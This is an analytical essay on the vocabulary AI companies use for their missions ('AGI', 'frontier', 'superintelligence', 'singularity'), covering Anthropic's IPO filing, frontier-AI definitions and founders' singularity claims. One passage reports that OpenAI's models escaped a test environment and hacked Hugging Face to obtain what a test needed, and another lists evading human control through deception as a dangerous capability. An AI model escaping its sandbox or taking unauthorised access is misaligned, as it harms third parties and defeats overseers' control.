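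The directors must balance the company's purpose, the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects. The balance therefore depends on who chooses the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the founders' beliefs may matter more to the future of the mission than its wording does.

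*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a sceptical commentary in the Los Angeles Times, counts 42 uses of the capitalised phrase "Company Purpose" in the 318-page prospectus. It compares the purpose to "Don't be evil", the motto associated with Google's founders when that company went public, and points out that Google later paid a record penalty over users' privacy. Anthropic warned investors that it could not assure them it would achieve its purpose.

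Anthropic's IPO filing also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies did not develop and deploy it responsibly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* called the filing one of the wildest of the decade, and the Los Angeles Times commentary found it extraordinary that a company would tell investors it was playing with fire. Mowshowitz, by contrast, complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most problems of controlling AI as routine, and wanted to claim a big mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company".

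They were judging the document by different standards. A warning of human extinction is very strange for a prospectus, but this one was restrained compared with what people at Anthropic had been saying for years. A warning in a prospectus is also weak evidence of sincere belief, because listing a danger there better protects the company if shareholders later sue. But Anthropic did not need to mention extinction to sell shares in a fast-growing software business, and the warning evidently did not frighten buyers away. On 17 November the company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. A day later it priced 980 million at $83, for a total of about $81 billion.

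Mowshowitz also described the core of the business plan in the prospectus as "closing the loop", which he equated with recursive self-improvement, an idea a singularitarian of 2000 would have recognised. He reported that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. Vinge had also expected competition to drive people towards recursive self-improvement.

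## How the companies came to share the word "frontier"

By the summer of 2023, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all using the word "frontier" for their most advanced products, though they never shared a statement of purpose. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. There is always a best model, so a company can say it builds frontier models without predicting AGI, superintelligence or anything else.

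### Early uses

The adjective "frontier" is much older than these companies. *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on the blog Making Science Public, cites a 1955 example from the Oxford English Dictionary, about guided missiles, in which the word meant pioneering. The phrase "frontier AI" began to appear in the news in about 2018, often in Chinese sources. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that the science minister wanted to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues", and in 2019 Chinese researchers discussed the ethics of "frontier AI" in medicine. The minister and the researchers meant new and advanced AI, not especially dangerous AI.

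Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, was therefore mistaken when he wrote in October 2023 that OpenAI had coined the term. But people at the AI companies helped give it a narrower meaning that year. In March Anthropic argued in "Core Views on AI Safety" that safety researchers needed to work on frontier systems. In May Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed two conditions for calling a model "frontier". It had to be close to or above the average abilities of the most capable existing models, and it had to differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The second condition was presumably there because a model much like its predecessors is less likely to bring new dangers.

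### Adding danger to the definition

The most influential definition followed in July, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used "frontier AI" in *Frontier AI Regulation* for powerful foundation models whose abilities could be dangerous enough "to pose severe risks to public safety". Foundation models learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The definition excludes a program that only designs poisons, however deadly, because the authors thought narrower laws would deal with it better.

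The paper gave four examples of sufficiently dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The last was the singularity movement's central fear, and the paper listed it alongside three dangers that an official could take seriously without any opinion about superintelligence.

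The definition uses the word "could" because the authors wanted some rules to apply before and during training, when nobody yet knows what a model will be able to do. They did not think any model then in use was dangerous enough to qualify, but considered it prudent to assume the next generation might be. Some of them preferred to define frontier developers as those trying to create new and broad capabilities, for instance by training a model with more computing power than any model already in use. Regulators could apply that test without first judging how dangerous a model might be.

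The 24 authors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not write on behalf of their employers. The people they thanked for feedback included Jack Clark of Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky, and Luke Muehlhauser, who had once run MIRI. So people with close ties to the movement's successors read the paper, but the acknowledgements do not show that any of them suggested the word "frontier". The paper also uses "benefit", "safe" and, in a footnote about a survey of experts, "AGI".

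### The Frontier Model Forum

On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a joint industry body to research safety and share good practice. They defined "frontier models" in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) as large machine-learning systems that can do many kinds of task and exceed the abilities of "the most advanced existing models".

This definition does not mention danger, and it is hard to apply literally. Once a company releases a model, it becomes an existing model, and it cannot exceed the best existing models if it is one of them. The Forum was open only to organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models, so on a strict reading no company could have qualified for long. The founders evidently meant companies whose new models tend to surpass all earlier models.

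Of the seven search terms, the announcement contains "frontier", "benefit" and "safe". It doesn't mention AGI, although that was OpenAI's stated goal. Google and Microsoft could therefore sign the text without adopting that goal. This may be one reason for the wording, but none of the four companies explained it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, did borrow the end of OpenAI's mission statement, saying he wanted AI to benefit "all of humanity".

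An analyst wrote in Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* that "frontier models" was not necessarily a widely accepted term yet. The British government soon helped it gain acceptance. It had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April, and by September it had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. It explained the new name with a definition almost identical to that of Anderljung and colleagues. In November it held an international summit on the risks of frontier AI.

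Each company has a safety framework that sets out what precautions a more capable model would require. Only Google DeepMind put "frontier" in the title, calling its version the Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic chose Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI chose Preparedness Framework. The word did not become part of their missions either, and is missing from OpenAI's one-sentence mission, Anthropic's legal purpose and Google DeepMind's 2026 "about" page.

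### Was GPT-4 a frontier model?

GPT-4 is a good test of the definitions of "frontier". OpenAI released it in March 2023, and it was still among the most capable models that July, but several generations of models had overtaken it by the end of 2026.

| Definition | GPT-4 in July 2023 | GPT-4 in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the most capable models of its time | yes | no |
| Shevlane's two conditions | probably | no |
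| Could pose severe risks to public safety | apparently not | apparently not |
| Exceeds the most advanced existing models | not after its release | no |
| Used more than 10^26 operations in training | no | no |

The answer in the third row changes over time. While OpenAI was training GPT-4, nobody could have ruled out dangerous capabilities, so the model would have counted as frontier AI under the definition of Anderljung and colleagues. It stopped counting once people had used it and found no such capabilities. The researchers called frontier AI "a dynamic category" and added that a model could also leave the category if society's defences improved.

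The last row comes from the same paper, which suggested a limit of 10^26 arithmetic operations as one simple way for a regulator to identify models that might be dangerous. In 2009 Legg had imagined a desktop computer that could do 10^15 operations per second. To reach the limit, it would have to run for

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{15}}=10^{11}\ \text{seconds}\approx 3{,}200\ \text{years}$$

Anderljung and colleagues estimated that this much computing would cost around $100 million or more. Developers plan how much computing they will use before training begins, so they and the regulator can know in advance whether the rules will apply.

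President Biden used the same number in an executive order later in 2023, when no model on the market had crossed it. According to Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the first to cross it was Grok 3, from Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. California has since written the number into law. The total computation used to train a model never falls, so unless the law changes, Grok 3 will remain a frontier model in California even if newer models far surpass it.

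Maldonado thinks the computing threshold has no strong technical basis. The research group Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though legislators meant to cover only a handful. Developers are also learning to get the same ability from less computing, or to copy much of a large model's behaviour into a small one that stays under the threshold. Maldonado wants the government to define frontier models by what they can do and update the definition regularly. That would keep the legal category closer to the ordinary meaning of "frontier", but developers would find it harder to know in advance which rules apply.

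### Legislators, recruits and investors

Even with these problems, "frontier" is more useful to a legislator than the words in the companies' missions. Recruits and investors also learn something different from each of the three terms.

| Reader | "AGI" | "Beneficial" | "Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | a future machine that experts define differently | a good intention that no inspector can check | a short list of present models and their makers |
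| Recruit | what the work is ultimately for | whom the work should help | a chance to work on the best models |
| Investor | an enormous market at an unknown date | a possible limit on profits | a leading product, few rivals and very high costs |

In 2023, the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* put the cost of developing the most capable models at tens of millions of pounds each and forecast that it would soon reach hundreds of millions or even billions. The word "frontier" therefore suits a company that is raising money, because it implies that few others can afford to compete and explains why the company needs so much.

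*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 post on a forum for effective altruists, compared these words to help people working on AI risk choose terms that would not put their audience off. The author thought "superintelligence" sounded like science fiction to many people, and that "AGI" did too and also struck some critics as marketing hype. "Frontier" seemed to be well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, who had heard it in Kennedy's "New Frontier" and the proposed Endless Frontier Act, but anyone who used it might seem sympathetic to the industry.

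The post is good evidence that people close to the companies chose words for their audiences, but its author was not writing on behalf of any of them. A reader added a remark by Ilya Sutskever, who regretted that OpenAI had chosen to "double down on the term AGI". He found the term confusing, rather than embarrassing, because it emphasised generality above all else. He said GPT-3 was already general, but OpenAI didn't feel comfortable calling it AGI because it lacked human-level competence.

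### Objections to the word

Some critics dislike the associations of the word "frontier". In *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that Americans used the idea of a frontier to excuse conquest and exploitation, and that AI companies could do the same. They compare the companies' use of copyrighted data to the fights over water in the old West, and point out that OpenAI paid workers in Kenya little more than a dollar an hour to process disturbing material. In *The harms of terminology* (2024), Helfrich urges people to reject the term altogether.

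The word also has a long history in science, and the Chinese officials and researchers who used it in 2018 and 2019 were hardly thinking of the American West. But the blogger at Making Science Public links the scientific sense to the same American mythology. A stronger reply is that Schneier and Sanders mostly object to what companies do. They call for fair treatment of data workers and a public alternative to corporate AI, and the case for both would be just as good if everyone said "advanced AI".

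Others worry that the word favours the largest firms. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described the Forum as perhaps the first true AI lobby. Companies that define the frontier can present themselves as the obvious advisers on how to regulate it, and a licensing system could then keep smaller competitors out. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged both dangers. They proposed exempting models below the computing limit, to protect small and academic developers, and seeking detailed advice from universities and civil society. California applies its strictest rules only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue, so the largest firms there take on extra duties along with the label's prestige. California's approach addresses the worry about small competitors better than the worry about influence, since the companies' own staff had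 helped to write the 2023 definition.

Stilgoe mainly complained that the British government had let the industry set the summit's agenda, and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". The philosopher Seth Lazar answers a similar charge in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*. He defends thinking ahead about frontier systems, provided people stay humble about their predictions and consider only futures they can understand reasonably well from what they know now. Anderljung and colleagues also wrote that governments should deal urgently with the harms of existing AI, and that rules for frontier models should be one part of a broader policy. It is fair to ask whether officials have time for both, but replacing the word "frontier" would not settle that question.

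### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

The older term "superintelligence" remained in use alongside "frontier". Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a memo for policymakers, notes that the major laboratories increasingly present frontier development as a transition to superintelligence. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The companies had used "superintelligence" in posts and essays but mostly kept it out of their formal statements of purpose.

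Trump's reasons had little to do with the singularity. A week earlier, he had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Goertzel and Altman had also disliked the word. Trump replaced it with "super", which resulted in the movement's own term, "super intelligence".

The order gives that term a much weaker meaning. In the full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, "Super Intelligence" covers whatever the law already calls artificial intelligence, which probably includes spam filters. The order also refers to "frontier systems", but it doesn't use "AGI" or "safe", and it uses "benefit" only in a standard legal disclaimer.

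Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advised companies that the order changed very little for now. The order does not alter any statute or bind private parties, and it carries no penalties, although Trump later posted that the White House considered anyone who still said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". The order did give his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt.

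On the day of the order, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies joined Trump in signing voluntary safety commitments titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies' own word, "frontier", appeared in the subtitle, and the commitments applied to companies that train and deploy frontier models. The White House had named the document, so the companies' signatures are weak evidence that they had changed their own vocabulary.

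The government also changed its vocabulary gradually. In early December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI", and that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic still typically used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

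## What founders have said about the singularity in their own names

Altman, Musk and Hassabis have all used the word "singularity" when speaking for themselves, and by the summer of 2026 Altman and Musk were saying that the singularity had arrived. None of the complete mission texts from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic contains the word.

### "The Merge"

In *The Merge*, a December 2017 blog post, Altman wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess when humans and machines would merge, or when AI or a genetically enhanced species would surpass humans. Most guesses, he said, fell between 2025 and 2075. "People used to call this the singularity," he wrote. He suggested they had stopped because the prospect now felt "uncomfortable and real enough" that many avoided naming it at all, and because the word implied a single moment, whereas he expected a gradual process.

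Altman's first reason was that people avoided the word "singularity" because they had begun to believe in it, which is nearly the opposite of being embarrassed by an eccentric idea. But he was describing Silicon Valley in general and gave no examples, so the post is better evidence of his own view than of why OpenAI chose its wording.

Altman argued that people had already started to merge with machines. He said that people took instructions from their phones, that social media feeds determined how they felt, and that no single person understood the algorithms responsible. People improved AI, which changed people and helped design better chips. He doubted that anyone could stop this, because he thought scientists eventually achieve whatever physics allows. Unless people destroyed themselves first, he expected superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces all to arrive.

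He called a merge with machines "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet and only one can, so he wanted people and machines to form "one team". Otherwise, people might serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one.

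Altman's argument depends on a very loose definition of merging, with examples that ranged from electrodes in the brain to becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". If being absorbed in a phone counts as merging with it, being absorbed in a newspaper probably does too, and neither shows that minds and machines will ever join. Friends can also have conflicting interests, so friendship with a chatbot would not remove the rivalry that made a merge seem desirable.

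Hudson (2017) objected in a blog post that same month that the older singularity was about an unpredictable future, whereas Altman's merge was about human intelligence speeding up and assumed that the machines would want to bring people with them. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* makes the harsher criticism that even the outcome Altman considers good means the end of humanity. That depends on whether a person joined to a machine is still human. Max More's definition of transhumanism would count such a change as progress.

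"The Merge", Altman's personal account of the future, contains only one of the seven search terms, "singularity". That term does not appear in the Charter that OpenAI published four months later.

### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman (2025) opened his February blog post "Three Observations" with OpenAI's formal mission and wrote that in some sense AGI was "just another tool". In June, in "The Gentle Singularity" on the same blog, he wrote that OpenAI was "before anything else" a "superintelligence research company". The June post contains five of the seven search terms, all except "frontier" and "transhuman".

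Sam Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" began by declaring that humanity was "past the event horizon". A traveller can cross the event horizon of a large enough black hole without noticing, but can't return, and Altman's singularity is gentle in much the same way. He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes while intelligence and energy became abundant. He thought each new ability would amaze people for a while and then seem ordinary. "The singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly," he wrote. He also thought some people would probably choose to "plug in" to brain-computer interfaces.

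Altman described progress as one smooth exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Any exponential curve looks this way from every point on it. Something that doubles every year will be 1,024 times as large in ten years and was 1/1,024 as large ten years ago, whatever the date. The curve's appearance therefore cannot show that a takeoff has started.

An exponential also never reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense. For that, the percentage growth rate itself has to rise as the quantity grows. Suppose a quantity *x* starts at 1 and grows by 10 per cent a year at first, and that its growth rate rises in proportion to its size:

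$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{x^2}{10},\qquad x(t)=\frac{10}{10-t}$$

It reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine and 100 after 9.9, and it has no finite value at ten. Real machines would hit some limit before then, but growth in the last year would not feel gentle.

The mechanism Altman described could produce a curve of this kind. He thought the most significant use of advanced AI might be to speed up AI research, and wrote that the rate of progress would be "quite different" if researchers could do a decade's work in a month. He called the existing tools a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also imagined robots building more robots, after people had made the first million in the ordinary way. "The Gentle Singularity" needs something to slow these loops to justify its title, such as the unavoidable delays in Amodei's argument about biology, but Altman relied mainly on people's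 ability to get used to things.

He did not think a good outcome was automatic. He wanted developers first to solve the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably act on what people want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. This order resembles OpenAI's original promise to spread AI as broadly "as is possible safely".

### "Humanist superintelligence"

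Suleyman launched a superintelligence team at Microsoft in November 2025. An agreement with OpenAI had previously barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI itself and limited the size of the models it could train, as Fortune (2025) reported.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) defined AGI as an AI that matches people at all tasks, and superintelligence as one that goes far beyond that. But in a Project Syndicate article, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he called for "domain-specific superintelligence" that would always remain subordinate to humanity. These descriptions are hard to combine, because a machine that was brilliant only at medical diagnosis would not be superintelligent by his own definition.

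Although Suleyman used the movement's word "superintelligence", he also rejected a system that could improve itself endlessly, which was how Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to surpass people. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". Unlike Altman's "singularity", Suleyman's phrase "humanist superintelligence" was also company language. On Microsoft's AI website, he defines it as advanced AI that stays controllable and "firmly in service to humanity".

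### The announcements of 2026

In January Musk said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he compared to an event horizon because nobody could turn back (LaPresse, 2026). On 31 January he wrote that Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to each other, was "just the very early stages of the singularity", and added that people were using less than a billionth of the Sun's power (Ma, 2026). The remark about the Sun suggests that he thought nearly all the growth was still to come, so he seems to see the singularity both as a point people have already passed and as a long process that has barely begun.

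The earliest dated use of Hassabis's phrase "foothills of the singularity" is from 19 May 2026, when he closed Google's developer conference with it. He had planned the line. "We debated it back and forth," he said in Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, and he explained that he wanted to be authentic about his view of AGI. He used "singularity" to mean "the era that we're in".

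At Stanford that week, Hassabis put the era slightly later. He said that AGI would probably arrive in about 2030, give or take a year, and would be so transformative that it would effectively begin "a new human era" (transcript in McDowell, 2026). The foothills, he said, were the first signs of it, such as AI agents becoming useful at work. He expected ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. His description is closer to Karnofsky's transformative AI than to Vinge's singularity, because it is based on AI's effect on society and does not require the future to become unforeseeable. Hassabis also said that by "solve intelligence" DeepMind had meant building AGI.

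Google DeepMind's "about" page did not adopt his new word. Six months after the speech it still described the goal as AGI.

Anthropic's founders have spoken about the singularity in different ways. In May 2026, Clark tried to imagine "a positive singularity" in a short story in his personal newsletter, *Import AI 458*. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejected the idea of a sudden singularity. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that he prefers the term "the AI exponential".

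Altman's plainest statement came on a podcast released on 25 July: "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took this to mean that AI could now improve itself. Altman recalled that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch "in a very not-serious way". A few days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to get what they needed for the test. Musk replied to a post about recent advances, including the hack, "We are in the Singularity."

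Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, about Altman's claim. Jackson thought a singularity would require an AI to set its own goals and keep itself running. The models had been pursuing a task people gave them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

Altman was more cautious by the end of the year. On 30 November he called for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. He would let the limits rise as safety measures improved and as "human capabilities grow", which leaves room for enhancing people. In an essay that OpenAI published the same day, he and Brockman wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over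 its future. They suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, they also strongly opposed a gradual handover of control to AI, a risk that could make even a slow singularity unsafe.

Altman then described the world as on the "eve of the singularity", in a remark quoted in Vice's *What Is 'The Singularity' and Should You Be Afraid?*. By his account, humanity was already past the event horizon in June 2025 and in the singularity in July 2026, a few months before this remark. He must have been using "singularity" in at least two senses, or speaking loosely.

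### One word, several predictions

| Speaker | What the singularity is | When | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | superhuman minds make the future unforeseeable | probably 2005–2030 | superhuman AI exists and forecasts still work |
| Kurzweil | people merge with AI after decades of exponential growth | about 2045 | no merger by the late 2040s |
| Altman, 2025 | a gradual change that people get used to | already under way | hard to say, short of progress stalling |
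| Musk, 2026 | a point of no return | already past | people stop or reverse the process |
| Hassabis, 2026 | the new era around the arrival of AGI | about 2030 | no AGI by the early 2030s, or AGI with little effect |

Altman and Kurzweil use "singularity" for different events, so Altman's claim that it has begun is compatible with Kurzweil's prediction that it is 19 years away. Kurzweil also predicts a much sharper change. He has claimed that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years' worth of progress, and he expects AI to reach human level in 2029, well before humans merge with it.

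Altman's version conflicts with Vinge's more directly. In "The Gentle Singularity" he predicted that systems able to find new insights would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. The first forecast came true. By August 2026 the most capable models were beginning to produce original discoveries, Axios reported, and OpenAI said that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In Vinge's singularity the old models of the world fail, so if people had already been in it, Altman should have had more trouble predicting even a year ahead.

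### Brains, ageing and implants

Altman and Musk have also put money into projects that match transhumanist aims. In 2018 MIT Technology Review reported that Altman had paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to join the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains well enough for someone to upload their contents later. The magazine reported in 2023 that he had invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, which wants to add ten years to healthy human life. He also co-founded Merge Labs, which works on brain-computer interfaces. Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016.

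Altman's deposit for a place on Nectome's waiting list is the smallest of these payments but the best evidence of belief, because it could not make him any money. He presumably thought there was some chance that the service would work, though the deposit was refundable and did not commit him to much. Retro might be a good investment even for someone with no wish to live to 150, because a treatment for the diseases of old age would have an enormous market. Neuralink gave its first implants to people with paralysis, which is an ordinary medical use. Its implants would serve a transhumanist aim if healthy people used them to become more capable, as Musk hopes they eventually will. Even that aim is separate from the singularity, since someone can want a better brain without expecting machines to transform the world.

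### Is the word just publicity?

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that chief executives make outlandish claims as part of the job and that, as far as he knows, none of them has defined "singularity". He finds that the world in 2026 meets none of the usual definitions. People can still switch machines off and have not merged with them, and no AI far surpasses humans at everything, as I. J. Good's hypothetical machine would. He thinks Hassabis's "foothills" claim is safer.

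Musk is the easiest founder to criticize. Electrek (2026) notes that in 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026, and that Tesla's sales were falling while he talked about the singularity. His January podcast coincided with a $20 billion funding round for xAI. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes many of Altman's statements as more like "hustles" or "pitches" than serious thought about the future, and criticizes him for hardly admitting any downside in "The Gentle Singularity". That is a little unfair, since Altman predicts in the essay that whole classes of jobs will disappear and says the safety problems still need solving.

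Hassabis explained what he meant by "singularity" within hours of using the word, and Musk gave at least a rough definition in January, so Marcus is wrong that nobody has defined it. Altman was also writing about the singularity in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. His post said that people were addicted to their phones and that humanity might not last, so it seems unlikely to have been meant as advertising for an AI laboratory.

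Hassabis admitted to choosing some of his words for effect. He told Axios in *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that they were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted his warning to make governments, economists and the public prepare faster. His interviewer at Stanford had heard that Google's press team might not have been thrilled with his wording. Hassabis also suspected that some of his peers sounded too certain about the future, perhaps because they were raising money.

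The August article in Axios cites two events at Google as evidence that the leaders mean what they say: Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory to concentrate on AGI, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to start a company that aims to automate AI research. Dean's move is fairly good evidence, because founding a company takes more commitment than using a word. Hassabis's change of role is harder to interpret because it was part of a restructuring that followed delays to Google's models.

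Altman did not use the word "singularity" with every audience. At Amazon's conference for business customers on 1 December 2026, he spoke of a "new renaissance", according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). His claims there were no less bold. He predicted that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knew of in the universe.

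## Why the companies' language differed from the movement's

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all used the word "singularity" when speaking for themselves, so personal taste alone does not explain its absence from their companies' mission texts. The founders may have hidden beliefs that would have damaged their credibility, or they may not have shared the movement's wider beliefs. They may also have chosen words to suit particular readers, such as recruits, investors, regulators and tax authorities. The movement's terms may also have been too vague to guide a company.

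### Eleven texts and seven words

| Text | "AGI" | "benefit" | "safe" | "frontier" | "superintelligence", "singularity" or "transhuman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind founders' Edge essay, 2015 | – | yes | yes | – | – |
| DeepMind mission slide, 2017 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind "about" page, 2026 | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| OpenAI launch post, 2015, as first published | – | yes | yes | – | – |
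| OpenAI early "about" page, undated | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| OpenAI mission in tax returns, 2016–2023 | – | yes | yes | – | – |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| OpenAI mission in tax return, 2024 | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Anthropic launch announcement, 2021 | – | yes | yes | – | – |
| Anthropic legal purpose, 2026 | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Frontier Model Forum announcement, 2023 | – | yes | yes | yes | – |

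"Benefit" is in ten of the eleven texts, "safe" in eight and "AGI" in four. The last column is empty all the way down.

This set of texts is small and hand-picked, and nearly half of it comes from OpenAI. The texts also differ greatly in length. DeepMind's slide has about ten words, so it had little room for any of the seven search terms. A word search can also miss ideas, such as AGI, which OpenAI's launch post describes without naming.

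The absence of the word "singularity" from the companies' language does not show that the founders avoided it deliberately. They might have written it and crossed it out, or it might never have occurred to them. Even the OpenAI founders' emails, which document the change from "general AI" to "digital intelligence", contain no explanation for it.

The companies also avoided the movement's language less than the last column suggests. Legg had proposed the name AGI for Goertzel's book, so a company that used it was using a term from the movement's own circles. In 2023 OpenAI wrote about superintelligence in company posts and set up a team to work on a problem close to Yudkowsky's friendly AI. The companies adopted the movement's terms for machines, but not its terms for a turning point in history or for human enhancement.

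This objection works well for OpenAI from about 2018 and for Google DeepMind today. It works less well for DeepMind before 2014, which left even "AGI" off its website, and for Anthropic, whose complete texts do not contain the term. Using "AGI" also became weaker evidence of a connection as the term spread, because by 2026 an engineer could work on AGI for years without hearing of Goertzel.

### Hidden beliefs

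If the founders were hiding their beliefs, one would expect them to have been bolder in private than in public, and more open once those beliefs stopped being embarrassing. DeepMind's early years fit this pattern well. Hassabis spoke about AGI at the Summit, but the company's website offered learning algorithms and mobile games. The founders then negotiated with Google over who would control AGI, though they were not advertising it publicly. By 2026, when the whole industry was talking about AGI, DeepMind mentioned it on its "about" page.

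The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026), a review of Mallaby's book, adds that Suleyman was dismayed by how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of employees. The reviewer does not say what he was dissembling about, so this is weak support.

Concealment explains OpenAI's language much less well, because Altman had written publicly about superhuman machines and human extinction ten months before its launch.

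The association could still be damaging in 2026. In April a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, and police arrested a suspect who had cited Yudkowsky's influence. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". Yet three months after the attack Altman said on a podcast that the singularity had arrived, so by then fear for his reputation cannot have been keeping him from using the word.

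A company can choose a milder word without concealing its aims. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan makes this point about effective altruists in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. A critic had faulted them for practices such as advising people on how to talk to journalists and "avoiding needless controversy", and Brennan replies that all social movements do these things. A reasonable test is whether readers come away with a false idea of what the company is trying to do. DeepMind's website probably failed this test. OpenAI's launch post passed because the founders used a mild phrase for their goal but told readers how powerful the result might be.

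### Different beliefs

Founders who did not share the movement's beliefs would be expected to avoid its vocabulary even among sympathetic listeners. Hassabis did so in 2010, when he discussed AGI and neuroscience in comments to Kurzweil's website but did not mention a singularity. Amodei went further and argued at length against a sudden singularity, though he still hoped people would live much longer.

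This explanation fits Legg and Altman less well. Legg expected an intelligence explosion before he helped found DeepMind. Altman published "The Merge" four months before OpenAI published a Charter that mentions neither a merge nor a singularity.

A mission statement has to represent a group. At DeepMind, Legg and Suleyman held different beliefs, and several of OpenAI's founders have no documented tie to the movement. A statement that all the founders could sign would naturally include what they agreed on, such as the hope that AI would benefit people, and leave out what only some of them expected. The word "singularity" could therefore be missing from a company's texts even if its best-known founder believed in it. This is a guess, because no published document shows the founders negotiating the wording this way.

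### Particular readers

If the audience decided the wording, the same person should have used different words for different audiences at about the same time, as Altman did. In June 2025 he called OpenAI a "superintelligence research company" on his blog. That November he signed a tax return that gave OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2026 he talked about the singularity to podcast listeners and about a "new renaissance" to Amazon's business customers.

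This explanation also has the best direct evidence from when the language was written. Musk wrote that the whole point of the 2015 announcement was "to attract top talent", and Brockman and Sutskever also had recruits in mind.

The idea that the companies chose their words to suit their audiences is hard to test, because almost any wording suits some reader. A testable version would have to predict which audiences would dislike which words, and some of the founders' choices would then be surprising. For example, Legg gave a talk on the singularity to neuroscientists, and Hassabis used the word at Google's developer conference, which reportedly displeased the press team. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of existential risks, though perhaps partly for legal protection.

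### Vague words

If the companies avoided the movement's terms because they were too vague, the terms they chose instead should be more definite. The best example is the OpenAI Charter's economic definition of AGI. The founders' conflicting uses of "singularity" suggest why a company might want a more definite term.

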